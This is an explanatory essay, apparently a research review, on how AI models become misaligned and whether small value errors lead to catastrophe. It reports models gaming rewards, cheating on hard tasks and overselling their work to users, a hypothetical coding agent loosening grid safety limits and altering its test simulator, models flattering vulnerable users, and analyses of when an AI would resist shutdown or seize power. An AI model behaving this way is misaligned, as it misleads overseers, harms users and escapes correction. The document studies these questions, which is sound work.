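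The match is only rough. All four dark versions scored higher on Machiavellianism than on any other trait, even the ones trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic. The human pattern for narcissism is also weak. A statistical model built from the volunteers' other results explained about 54% of the variation in psychopathy, but predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone.

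The fine-tuned models also answered only with numbers or a choice between two options, and choosing a lie on a form is very different from deceiving a user over several days of work. The training had left the models poor at following ordinary instructions. A model that has read a great deal about manipulative people could reproduce the way their traits cluster without having anything like their psychology. That may not matter much for forecasting behaviour, because if one vice usually comes with certain others, a developer who finds the first knows which others to look for.

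### Easy to disturb, but not in every direction

Thirty-six statements can shift a model's answers about lying and harm, even after it has learned from an enormous body of text and gone through safety training. This is unsettling, and it looks like the sensitive dependence that some pessimists see in human concern for others, though it is much clearer than anything in the human evidence.

But the direction of the change matters more than its size. Vetter and colleagues trained their control copies on just as many examples of good advice, and this changed almost nothing. Mirror-image questionnaires made models less dark than they were originally. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misbehaviour of a model that insecure code had made misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* argues that good examples can sometimes do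 harm too. In general, though, these models tolerate a lot of further training and are sensitive to a particular kind of evidence about how they should behave.

The bad examples don't seem to cause misalignment by undoing safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, because of a few narrow faults, and became broadly misaligned after the same fine-tuning, much as the ordinary version did.

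If developers build the first human-level systems similarly, a mistake in one part of training could make a model misbehave in situations they never thought to check. A fault that spreads this widely is at least easy to find. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 16.7% of suitable questions, the lowest rate Vetter and colleagues found after bad advice. The chance that 30 independent answers would all look fine is 0.833^30, or less than half a percent. This assumes the model isn't hiding anything. A narrow fault that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to catch.

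### When cheating earns the reward

Companies reward models for results, and sometimes a model can get the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can arise in ordinary training, whereas companies don't set out to train their products on insecure code or psychopathic questionnaires.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to the information lost when developers reduce everything they want to a score. The problem is the gap between how good an answer is and the score it gets. For example, a checker that examines only the final line of a mathematical argument gives the same score to a sound proof and to a fabricated one with the right answer, so training favours whichever is easier to produce.

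Cheating should appear where it earns more reward than honest work. Suppose, for example, a faked result passes the check 80% of the time. Honest work earns more reward on an easy task, where it succeeds 95% of the time, but faking earns more on a hard task, where honest work succeeds only 30% of the time. A model trained on both would learn to do the easy tasks honestly and cheat on the hard ones, without having a general goal of deceiving.

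In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat, or "reward hack", in environments from Anthropic's real training. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), these models also became misaligned on safety tests and realistic agent tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard alignment training made the model behave safely in chat-like exchanges, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. It also reports that the wider misalignment disappeared when the model had learned from documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

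That last result is the most informative. What the model had read about cheating apparently matters a great deal, and it shouldn't if the reward produced the wider misbehaviour directly. Something similar happens with people. A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't come to think of himself as a liar, but a clerk who falsifies the accounts may, and may then find the next dishonest act easier. So the reward produces the cheating, but the cheating seems to lead to other misbehaviour in much the same way as it does in people.

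The finding needs independent confirmation. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that Anthropic's study used models that outsiders can't inspect and gave few details of the training, so it is hard to repeat or to extend to other models. The OpenAI researchers who found the toxic persona got a milder result. Their models learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks and became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The researchers did produce broad misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward gives a model far less information than a worked example, so they infer that a generally bad character must be easy to reach through training, perhaps because the model already represents one.

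Eshuijs and colleagues ran experiments on 11 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models gave advice to simulated users, and another model supplied the reward by estimating how satisfied each user would be. Half the users wanted encouragement to do something bad for them or agreement with their politics, while the others were open to good advice. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks about smoking to stay thin and is told she would "be a fool not to try", while a tired new parent who also asks about smoking gets suggestions for managing stress.

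The reward mainly causes this, but larger models didn't always respond to it the same way. Larger models exploited susceptible users less when playing a therapist (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more when playing a general assistant (0.81), and political flattery showed a similar upward trend. Any one of these experiments alone would have suggested a clear but misleading effect of model size. Further tests showed that the reversal came from details such as the model's role and whether it had to infer a user's weakness from how they wrote.

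Most standard safety tests also failed to predict which models would go wrong. One reason for optimism is that the reward could only strengthen behaviour that a model already produced in its own attempts. A model that almost never gives harmful advice therefore has few chances to be rewarded for it.

### How the models behave at work

Experiments show what bad training can do, but to judge how misaligned commercial models are in practice, we also need reports from people who use them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose complaint about unfinished work was discussed earlier, based his 2026 assessment mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them very difficult tasks and left them to work on their own for long periods.

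He once asked Opus 4.5 to do a small research project that included reproducing a published result, and told it to be thorough. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asks a model whether it has followed all its instructions, it typically admits at once that it hasn't. On very hard tasks, he found that cheating was quite common and that the models' reports didn't make the cheating clear. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the reports and concluded that all was well. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

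Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mainly from rewarding models on tasks that are hard to check. His account fits the example of the faked result, because the faults are worst where honest success is least likely and checking is weakest. He doesn't think the models have a coherent bad goal or are deliberately sabotaging his work, and he hasn't seen one of Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. He would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but he warns that traits that go together in people may not go together in AIs. The models' ready confessions support this warning, since a human fraud usually defends the story when asked about it.

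His evidence is anecdotal, with no rates or comparison group, so it falls short of the standards Summerfield and colleagues want for research on scheming. But he is unusually clear about the conditions under which the problems appear, and he says other people outside the AI companies have told him of similar experiences.

Developers have described their models more favorably. Greenblatt says that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, suggest that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are very well aligned. He attributes part of the difference between that account and his own to his unusual use of the models, and part to Anthropic relying too much on its own measurements and experience. He thinks these don't explain all of it, and that commercial incentives to play down problems may explain some of the rest.

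The difference in use could explain a great deal. Suppose that a model oversells its work on 1% of routine tasks and 40% of very hard ones. A developer whose tests include 5% very hard tasks will find a rate of about 3%, while a user whose tasks are 80% very hard will find a rate of about 32%. Both measurements would be correct. The two may also be answering different questions, because a model can oversell much of its work and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

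The hard tasks matter more for forecasts about more capable systems. Greenblatt expects that people will eventually have to hand over much of the research on AI safety to AIs, and even experts struggle to judge the quality of this work. He gives about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be much reduced within a year, and about 45% that they will be almost gone. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist wherever work is very difficult to check. He also worries that if companies keep the training methods whose models look best in use, they may favour a model that games its training and hides this from customers over one that does so openly.

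### How much good behaviour should count

If an AI's bad behaviour counts as evidence about its alignment, its good behaviour must too, as Carlsmith argued against the pessimists. But one success and one failure needn't count equally.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of unfamiliar situations if a hopeful hypothesis is true, and in 30% if a gloomy one is. A failure is three times as likely under the gloomy hypothesis, so seeing one triples the odds in its favour. A success is 90% likely under the hopeful hypothesis and 70% likely under the gloomy one, so it raises the odds of the hopeful one by a factor of only about 1.3. It therefore takes four or five independent successes to cancel out one failure, but most models produce far more successes than that. Over a long series of such tests, the results would favour the hopeful hypothesis if the model failed less than about 19% of the time.

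The kind of failure matters as well as the number. In November 2025, Carlsmith observed that when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for a recognisable purpose, such as finishing a task or being helpful, or while acting out a recognisable character. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had turned on people in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. Greenblatt's observations and the fine-tuning experiments fit the same description. But Carlsmith isn't sure that this familiarity is more than superficial. Some of the private reasoning that researchers have published strikes him as creepy and alien, and he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of present models would look strange if we really understood them.

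The standard reply to anyone reassured by the good behaviour of present agents is that these agents couldn't take over the world if they tried, so their behaviour is little evidence about a system that could. This reply adds a third hypothesis to the arithmetic, that a model behaves well until it has a real chance of seizing power. If this hypothesis also predicts success in 90% of ordinary situations, no number of ordinary successes can distinguish it from the hopeful hypothesis.

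This is correct, but ordinary failures don't help distinguish the two hypotheses either. A capable schemer would have good reason to avoid skipping half a research project and then admitting it when asked, so the sloppiness Greenblatt describes is, if anything, slight evidence that the models he used weren't skilled schemers. If pessimists dismiss present good behaviour as irrelevant to how a superintelligence would act, they can't use present cheating as evidence of how it would act.

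Carlsmith anticipates the reply and separates two problems that it conflates. A model might be behaving well to mislead its developers, in which case its test results don't show what it will do with real power. Or it might be sincere, but its good behaviour might not carry over to situations that offer such power. He compares the second problem to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, which suggests that they work in an alien way, but they are still reliable enough to use on pictures unlike their training images. He accepts that an AI able to destroy the world would have to be far more reliable, and that strange motives would make its behaviour harder to predict.

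The comparison is more reassuring about the first human-level systems than about a superintelligence. Developers will probably train the human-level systems with methods similar to today's, and can test them with limited powers before trusting them with more. The comparison is also imperfect because power would help an agent achieve almost any goal it had, while mislabeling a photograph of a cat doesn't help a classifier achieve anything.

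In small-scale experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, models learned to treat susceptible users differently from cautious ones because flattering the susceptible users earned more reward. Developers don't reward successful takeovers in training, so this doesn't show that a model would learn to wait for a chance to take over. But a tester who posed only as a cautious user would have seen considerate responses, and would have had no reason to suspect that susceptible users were getting different ones.

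## Whether small errors in values lead to large losses

Suppose that developers get an AI's values nearly right and that the AI isn't hiding anything. The counting argument then depends on how much harm the remaining error would do. A fairly wide range of values would be acceptable if people could live well under an AI with roughly human values, but only an exact copy of human values would be acceptable if the slightest error could ruin the future.

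### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky claimed in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In his best-known example, an AI shares every human value except our dislike of repetition. It works out which experience is best, then has everyone relive it forever. Carlsmith discusses two more of Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that didn't care about contact with reality might put people in pleasant simulations, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a busy, successful civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

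Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that these are just one species' tastes, and that very different beings might find great value in their own goals. He worries that the future would be pointless, but doesn't mind if people today would find it bizarre.

A successful mind won't necessarily dislike repetition just because it has to learn. An AI that explores only to find the best experience can stop exploring once it finds that experience. Competition might force it to keep learning about its rivals, but it could do that without wanting variety for its own sake.

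An online reference entry, *complexity of value*, distinguishes fragility from complexity. Human values are complex if no short set of rules can capture them. They are fragile if leaving out even a small part of the rules could lead to results that most of us would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. Something can be complex without being fragile. French cooking would take a long book to describe, but the French would still eat well without onion soup.

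In 2024, Carlsmith gave a more exact definition. He calls values fragile if, when two agents' values would still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future that one of them optimises intensely will by default be worth little to the other. This is separate from whether reflection would bring the agents to the same values. People with slightly different outlooks might all come to agree, even though any remaining difference would be disastrous. Or they might never agree, yet each be perfectly happy in the others' ideal worlds. You have reason to fear your neighbour's ideal future only if your values would still differ after reflection and the difference matters a great deal.

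Fragility also needn't be mutual. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content in a world run by someone who wants as many as possible, but the reverse isn't true. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not object much to a lifeless universe full of paperclips.

### Measures that agree until someone maximises them

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The main argument for fragility uses a version called extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases can differ when someone maximizes one of them.

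Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison by the writer Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share track for a few stops, so you can take any of them if you're only going that far, but they end in towns a long way apart. Moral theories likewise agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they diverge when taken to extremes. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism would then have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

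If the two measures become completely unrelated at the extremes, we should expect the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong one to have about as much real value as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that an AI's values must be exactly right. He says anyone who makes the argument needs to explain much more fully when and why the measures diverge.

Suppose an AI scores each plan by adding a random error to its real value, and that the values and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, a plan's real value will then be half as far from the mean as its score is. High scores exaggerate how good the plans are, but searching harder still finds better plans.

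Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a loophole that gives it an enormous score whatever its real value. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan, so choosing by score works well. An AI that considers ten million is almost certain to find one and will choose it. A flawed objective could therefore work for years in present agents and then fail in a system that considers many more plans. But this happens only if such loopholes exist, and we can't infer from extremal Goodhart how common they are.

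### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about an AI whose objective omits something people care about. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as health or leisure, and assume that people always want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The AI's objective covers only some of them, and the AI keeps changing the world to raise its score, either until the score can go no higher or without limit.

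Their theorem is that people's utility will eventually fall below any level we name, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever route the AI takes. It needs two main assumptions. The first is that if we change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. (More precisely, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that level is closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns often make this true, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less than the last, while the sacrifices in others hurt more. The second assumption is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to reduce utility that far.

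A small example shows how this works. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be amounts of food, housing and clean air, which together can use up to 9 units of resources. Suppose that their true value to people is

ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*,

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. It rises more and more slowly as an amount grows, and falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. The AI's objective leaves out clean air, so it maximises ln *x* + ln *y*.

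| Food, housing, clean air | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4.4, 4.4, 0.2 | 2.96 | 1.35 |
| 4.49, 4.49, 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.91 |

At first the AI puts 6 idle units to work, and its score rises by exactly as much as people gain. After that, it can make more food and housing only by taking resources from clean air. The last step in the table raises its score by about 0.04 and leaves people worse off by more than 2. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, this route to catastrophe doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so the AI needn't want power or resist shutdown. It takes the resources because its objective gives it no reason to leave them there.

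Giving a good too little weight is a much less serious error than leaving it out. If the AI values clean air at a tenth of its true weight, so that it maximises ln *x* + ln *y* + 0.1 ln *z*, it will choose about 4.29 units each of food and housing and 0.43 of clean air. The true value of this outcome is 2.06, compared with a maximum of 3.30 from 3 units of each, so people still get well over half of the possible improvement. The weight would have to fall to about a ninetieth of the correct weight before people were no better off than when they started.

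Getting the shape of the values wrong can be worse than getting the weights wrong. Suppose the AI maximises *x* + *y* + 0.1*z*, with no diminishing returns. A unit of food or housing is always worth ten times as much to it as a unit of clean air, however little clean air is left, so it puts no resources into clean air. Even perfect weights wouldn't fix this, because an AI that maximised *x* + *y* + *z* would value 9 units of food and nothing else as much as 3 units of each.

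Developers therefore can't judge an error only by how small it looks, because giving clean air a tenth of its proper weight is fairly harmless in one objective and fatal in another.

The size of the disaster also depends on how much people need what the AI ignores. Suppose the true value were ln(1 + *x*) + ln(1 + *y*) + ln(1 + *z*), so that losing any one thing entirely would be bad but not disastrous. The value would start at 2.08, and an AI that ignored *z* would raise it to 3.41, out of a possible 4.16. The theorem doesn't guarantee disaster here because *z* can't fall low enough to do more damage. Clean air fits the first version of the example and onion soup fits the second, but it isn't obvious which version fits boredom.

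Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends articles or videos. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the community's well-being, but put only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises, the total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends up below where it started, no matter which two of the four the objective includes.

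They also describe ways to prevent this. If the AI in the food and housing example had to leave clean air at 1 unit, it would stop at the second row of the table, and people would keep all the gain. This is hard in practice because designers would need to protect things they hadn't thought of. People could also update the objective as they go. At the second row, another unit of clean air would be worth four times as much as another unit of food, so they could tell the AI to take air into account. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections can guarantee improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections. Developers can often meet these conditions with today's agents. A superintelligence might act too fast for people to correct it, or have its own reasons to interfere.

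### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how exact an objective has to be when it is fixed and scores only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the new code passes. A less capable agent would be harmless because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

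The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. But Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent has too many possible tricks for anyone to list. They prove that under certain conditions a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*a* bits of information about what people really want. Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about whichever specific outcome is easiest to achieve. *D* measures how much better the result must be than what an AI would produce by optimising an arbitrary objective.

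Suppose the lowest safe value is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, and an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That isn't obviously out of reach, since developers already train models on far more text, some of it about what people value. But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

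Their figures depend on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but human values have regularities. Two futures that differ by a single raindrop are equally good, and anyone who knows that torture is bad in one city can infer that it is bad in the next. Such regularities can greatly reduce the information needed to specify human values, just as the rule for addition is far shorter than a table of sums.

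Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that this grouping needn't shrink the requirement much, because similar outcomes may be about equally hard to bring about. But they still assume that the value of one group can't be inferred from the value of another, and moral principles allow that kind of inference. The theorem is strong evidence that nobody could make an objective safe by listing good outcomes one by one, but much weaker evidence about a system that has learned general ideas such as harm and consent.

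They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even an objective with very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only moderately, as in the second row of the table. Developers already apply some restraint, for example by penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour during reinforcement learning. But a restrained agent is less useful, so competition may push companies to relax the limits.

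### Are the usual examples small errors?

Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences in values are unusual. Removing boredom or consciousness from human values is a drastic change, like dropping clean air from the AI's objective, even if it looks minor when counted as one item on a long list. We can't infer from these examples what would happen if an AI cared about novelty slightly less than we do, or had a slightly unusual idea of what counts as new.

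Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that if we had an exact specification of worthwhile happiness in 1,000 bytes and began to alter it, its value would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for computer code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running, and for phone numbers. But getting the last digit of a map reference wrong may only take you to the house next door.

Whether a small error in an AI's values leads to a large loss depends partly on how the AI stores them. A trained network doesn't hold its values in a compact piece of code, and a very small change to its weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. But training on a few dozen questionnaire answers made models much more willing to accept harm. So even if a small change in values does little damage, a small mistake in training can produce a large change in values.

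Carlsmith's example, which is more realistic than a paperclip maximiser, is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary work it would behave much like an AI with the right concepts. It might do something terrible if it searched every possible future for the most "helpful" one, but it is far from clear how hard it would have to search to do so.

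Modern training could produce several of these errors. A pretrained model probably has the concept of boredom, but rewards often leave things out. For example, a reward for passing software tests doesn't depend on whether the agent's final report is honest. The overselling that Greenblatt describes is roughly what we would expect if agents neglected what their rewards left out.

### Testing the argument on people

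No two people have exactly the same values. If intense optimisation turned every slight difference in values into a total loss, each of us should regard almost any other person's ideal future as worthless.

Carlsmith makes this argument in detail, noting that some of his friends would be content to repeat the same bliss forever or to live in a pleasant simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards they would destroy nearly everything of value, even though they are human and have thought carefully about ethics. Two people who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about which kind was best, and then each would see the other as close to a paperclip maximiser. The conflict between selfish people is simpler, because each wants good things for themselves.

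A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that human minds vary a lot, even though they occupy a small region of the space of possible minds. A future that preserved human morality in general might still horrify a particular person.

Pessimists can answer that AIs will differ from us far more than we differ from one another, since people share a brain design, a body and much of their upbringing. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that every small difference is fatal. The dispute is then about how much difference is too much. Extremal Goodhart can't settle that, because it implies that two sets of values can favor very different outcomes at the extremes however similar they are.

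The fact that people manage to live together doesn't show that the differences in their values are harmless, because no one has ever had the power to rearrange a galaxy. Carlsmith observes that checks and balances exist partly so that we don't have to find out what each of us would do with such power. He thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, but he is judging a situation that has never occurred.

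One could accept the conclusion and trust nobody else with control of the future. Carlsmith points out that anyone who did so couldn't trust their future self either, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. The only safe ruler would be that person at that exact moment. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and it seems more like a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong than a serious position.

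A milder version is easier to defend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power an obedient AGI would give them. They worry about malicious or thoughtless people rather than tiny differences in taste, so their argument doesn't depend on fragility. It implies that even an AI whose values perfectly matched one person's could be a disaster for everyone else.

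### Would people agree after reflection?

Another response is to expect our differences in values to disappear once we have thought and learned enough. According to *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, different value systems might converge if facts about the world settle enough of philosophy and if pressure to make good decisions gradually removes each society's peculiar flaws. Some differences would survive but hardly matter. For example, if the United States had chosen other colours for its flag, it would probably be much the same country today.

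The flag is an example of a harmless difference, though, rather than of people coming to agree, so it supports the idea that values aren't very fragile better than it supports convergence. Carlsmith calls robust convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. Professional moral philosophers still disagree about whether pleasure is all that matters, although they might need far more time or knowledge than anyone has had to agree.

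Even if people would converge, we would need to know why before drawing any conclusion about AI. An AI that began with decent values might reach the same conclusions as we would if our agreement came mainly from facts and good reasoning, but it might not if we would agree only because we have similar brains.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* warns developers against permanently imposing the moral opinions of any person, nation or period, which it compares to letting the ancient Romans make their morals permanent. This advice doesn't assume people already agree, and it is good advice if values improve through argument and experience. But developers who follow it still have to choose a process for deciding what the future should be like, and an error in the process could matter as much as an error in the values. An error in the process would at least be easier to correct if the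 process allowed people to revise it.

### How hard will anyone optimise?

The human test seems alarming largely because we imagine each person as an all-powerful ruler who reduces their values to a single formula and maximises it. Most people don't treat their values that way. They want a good life for themselves and their families, and an extra galaxy wouldn't make that life much better. Some AIs might not try to optimise the future at all, and others might get nearly everything they wanted from a small share of its resources.

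One of Carlsmith's readers used population growth to argue that adding people who don't share our exact values isn't always bad for us. If it were, we should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, because each of us would have a larger share of the power. Few of us do, since other people also trade with us and invent things. The reader conceded that this might not hold for AIs that were warlike or allied against humans. The example also assumes that nobody can take what they want from everyone else, and a superintelligence might be able to.

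Sharing power among many AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. Carlsmith imagines a future divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks, which wouldn't be much better for people than a future of paperclips. He concludes that whoever cares about good things needs enough power to protect them, though not complete control.

Fragility could also make our ideal world worthless to an AI, just as the AI's ideal world would be worthless to us. The AI would then have much more to gain by seizing control, and might think it worth trying even with a poor chance of success. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this danger by credibly committing to give AIs some of what they want.

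An AI's slight concern for humans could also help us, if the AI gets diminishing value from the resources it uses for itself. Suppose an AI controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars and maximises ln *a* + 0.01 ln *h*, where *a* is the number of stars it uses for its own projects and *h* is the number it leaves to humans. It will leave us about 1% of the stars, or roughly a billion. If it maximises *a* + 0.01*h* instead, it will leave us none.

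## What separates mild from severe misalignment

Misalignment is mild if people can notice and correct it while they remain in control, and severe if it removes that control or destroys most of what people value. How much harm an AI does depends on its power as well as its values. A chess program puts no value on human life, yet it endangers nobody. An AI that shared every human value except a concern for clean air could make the planet unlivable if it controlled enough factories.

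An AI could also want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad suggests that one kind of dangerous AI would be prone to "rapid swamping", meaning it would value some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss of human control. Suppose an AI gives each paperclip one point and human disempowerment minus a billion. A billion and one paperclips would then outweigh disempowerment. But if the total value it places on paperclips levels off at a million points, no number of them would be enough.

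The harm an AI's bad values cause depends largely on how much power it has and whether people can still correct it. It also matters whether the AI cares about the distant future. Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to benefit from hacking into more computers. An AI whose failures all push in one direction can also do things that an erratic one can't.

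### Do strange motives lead to disaster?

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith published in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, breaks the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into steps:

1. If developers use anything like current methods, their AIs will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
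2. What such an AI wants most will be a world that is practically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to get what it wants most, because it will be able to take over the world and optimise hard for its values.
4. So a superintelligence that developers build this way will take over and create a practically worthless world.

Carlsmith thinks this updates an older argument, in which any AI whose values aren't exactly right leads to disaster. He has doubts about the first step but finds it plausible. For the sake of argument, he also accepts value fragility for any AI that optimises the long-term future extremely hard. He objects that developers don't have to build an AI that does this.

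Carlsmith takes two terms from Yudkowsky. A sovereign AI has values so good that people could let it run the future without being able to overrule it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but accepts correction and doesn't try to take over. Even a perfect sovereign would probably seize control, since it could do more good that way. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and leave people in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect the attempt to fail.

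An AI could be safe without accepting correction. Most people would resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. Carlsmith also wants AIs to accept shutdown and retraining, which is a stricter standard than we apply to people.

### When is it worth going rogue?

Carlsmith identifies four factors that determine whether an AI will try to seize power. Satisfaction is how much the AI likes its best option other than going rogue. Ambition is how much it wants the power it would gain. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

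His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even then she would have to leave the country and live under a false name. A simple version of her decision is that she steals if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *A* is her ambition, *F* is her failure aversion, *I* is her inhibition and *S* is her satisfaction with her present life. Suppose that *S* is 20, *A* is 100 and *F* is 80, on an arbitrary scale.

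| Situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of stealing | Does she steal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's example | 50% | 30 | −20 | No |
| Success is almost certain | 99% | 30 | 68.2 | Yes |
| She also has strong scruples | 99% | 90 | 8.2 | No |
| She finds a method that her scruples don't cover | 99% | 0 | 98.2 | Yes |

She wants the money just as much in every row. If success were certain and her scruples didn't apply, she would steal for anything even slightly better than her present life. Carlsmith thinks the superintelligence in the classic argument for catastrophe is in this position. It is so powerful that it needn't worry about failing, and it has so many ways to take over that it can avoid any it dislikes, so even a little ambition is enough to make it try.

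Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has a huge mixture of preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that a slight benefit justifies a takeover only if the takeover has almost no downside for the AI. People prevent theft by locking doors as well as by teaching children that stealing is wrong, and developers can likewise limit what an AI can do while they try to improve its motives. Such limits are much more realistic for the first human-level systems than for a superintelligence.

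Developers may also make AIs ambitious on purpose, which Carlsmith considers the most serious reason to expect ambition. A company might want an AI to help it grow over the next five years, which would give the AI some reason to acquire power. But few customers need an AI that optimises for the next million years. An AI that pursues a five-year goal only because someone told it to may also drop the goal when it gets new instructions.

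### Refusing to do something

Carlsmith's solution relies on motives that concern actions themselves, not their long-term results. Someone who is honest in this sense won't lie now even if that means they will tell five lies later. An AI could follow instructions in the same way. It would shut down if ordered to, even though it couldn't follow any more instructions afterwards. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

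He thinks motives of this kind can be rather strange and still safe. Suppose one AI values honesty and another values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI may still refuse to deceive people when it has a chance to take power. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would be a lie. If we trust Sally in a crisis, that disagreement alone gives us little reason to distrust Bob.

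An image classifier needs a reasonably accurate concept of a cat to sort photographs, but it would need a much better one to produce the most catlike image possible, because that search would exploit any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith thinks refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs, because the AI has to recognise and reject forbidden actions, and can then choose among the rest for other reasons. Even if it looked for the action that best fit a flawed concept of honesty, that action probably wouldn't be a takeover, whereas power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

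He observes that writers have argued that value is fragile, but not that corrigibility is comparably fragile. They would have to show that slightly changing how an AI makes decisions usually leads to a catastrophic grab for power, even when its behaviour in training stays the same. Corrigibility may still be fragile without such an argument. A strange concept of honesty may be safe as long as it doesn't change, but later training could weaken or replace it, much as the Dark Triad questionnaires weakened models' reluctance to accept harm.

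### Routes that scruples don't cover

The usual objection is that a capable agent will find a way around any list of forbidden actions. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully selected facts, and one that refuses to break the law might get the law changed.

The danger grows with the number of routes to power. If an AI has ten routes and its scruples have an independent 99% chance of blocking each, the chance that they block all ten is about 90%. With 1,000 routes, the chance that they block them all is less than one in 20,000. But a general aversion to taking control from people would block many routes at once, so the chances aren't independent. Carlsmith hopes that developers can teach an AI this aversion without listing every route, perhaps by simply telling it to be corrigible.

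Scruples also need the right weight. An AI will violate scruples that are too weak if the gain is large enough, but scruples that are too strong may make it useless, because almost any action carries some risk of breaking a rule. An AI that starts to understand the world through new concepts might also find that its old concept of lying no longer clearly applies.

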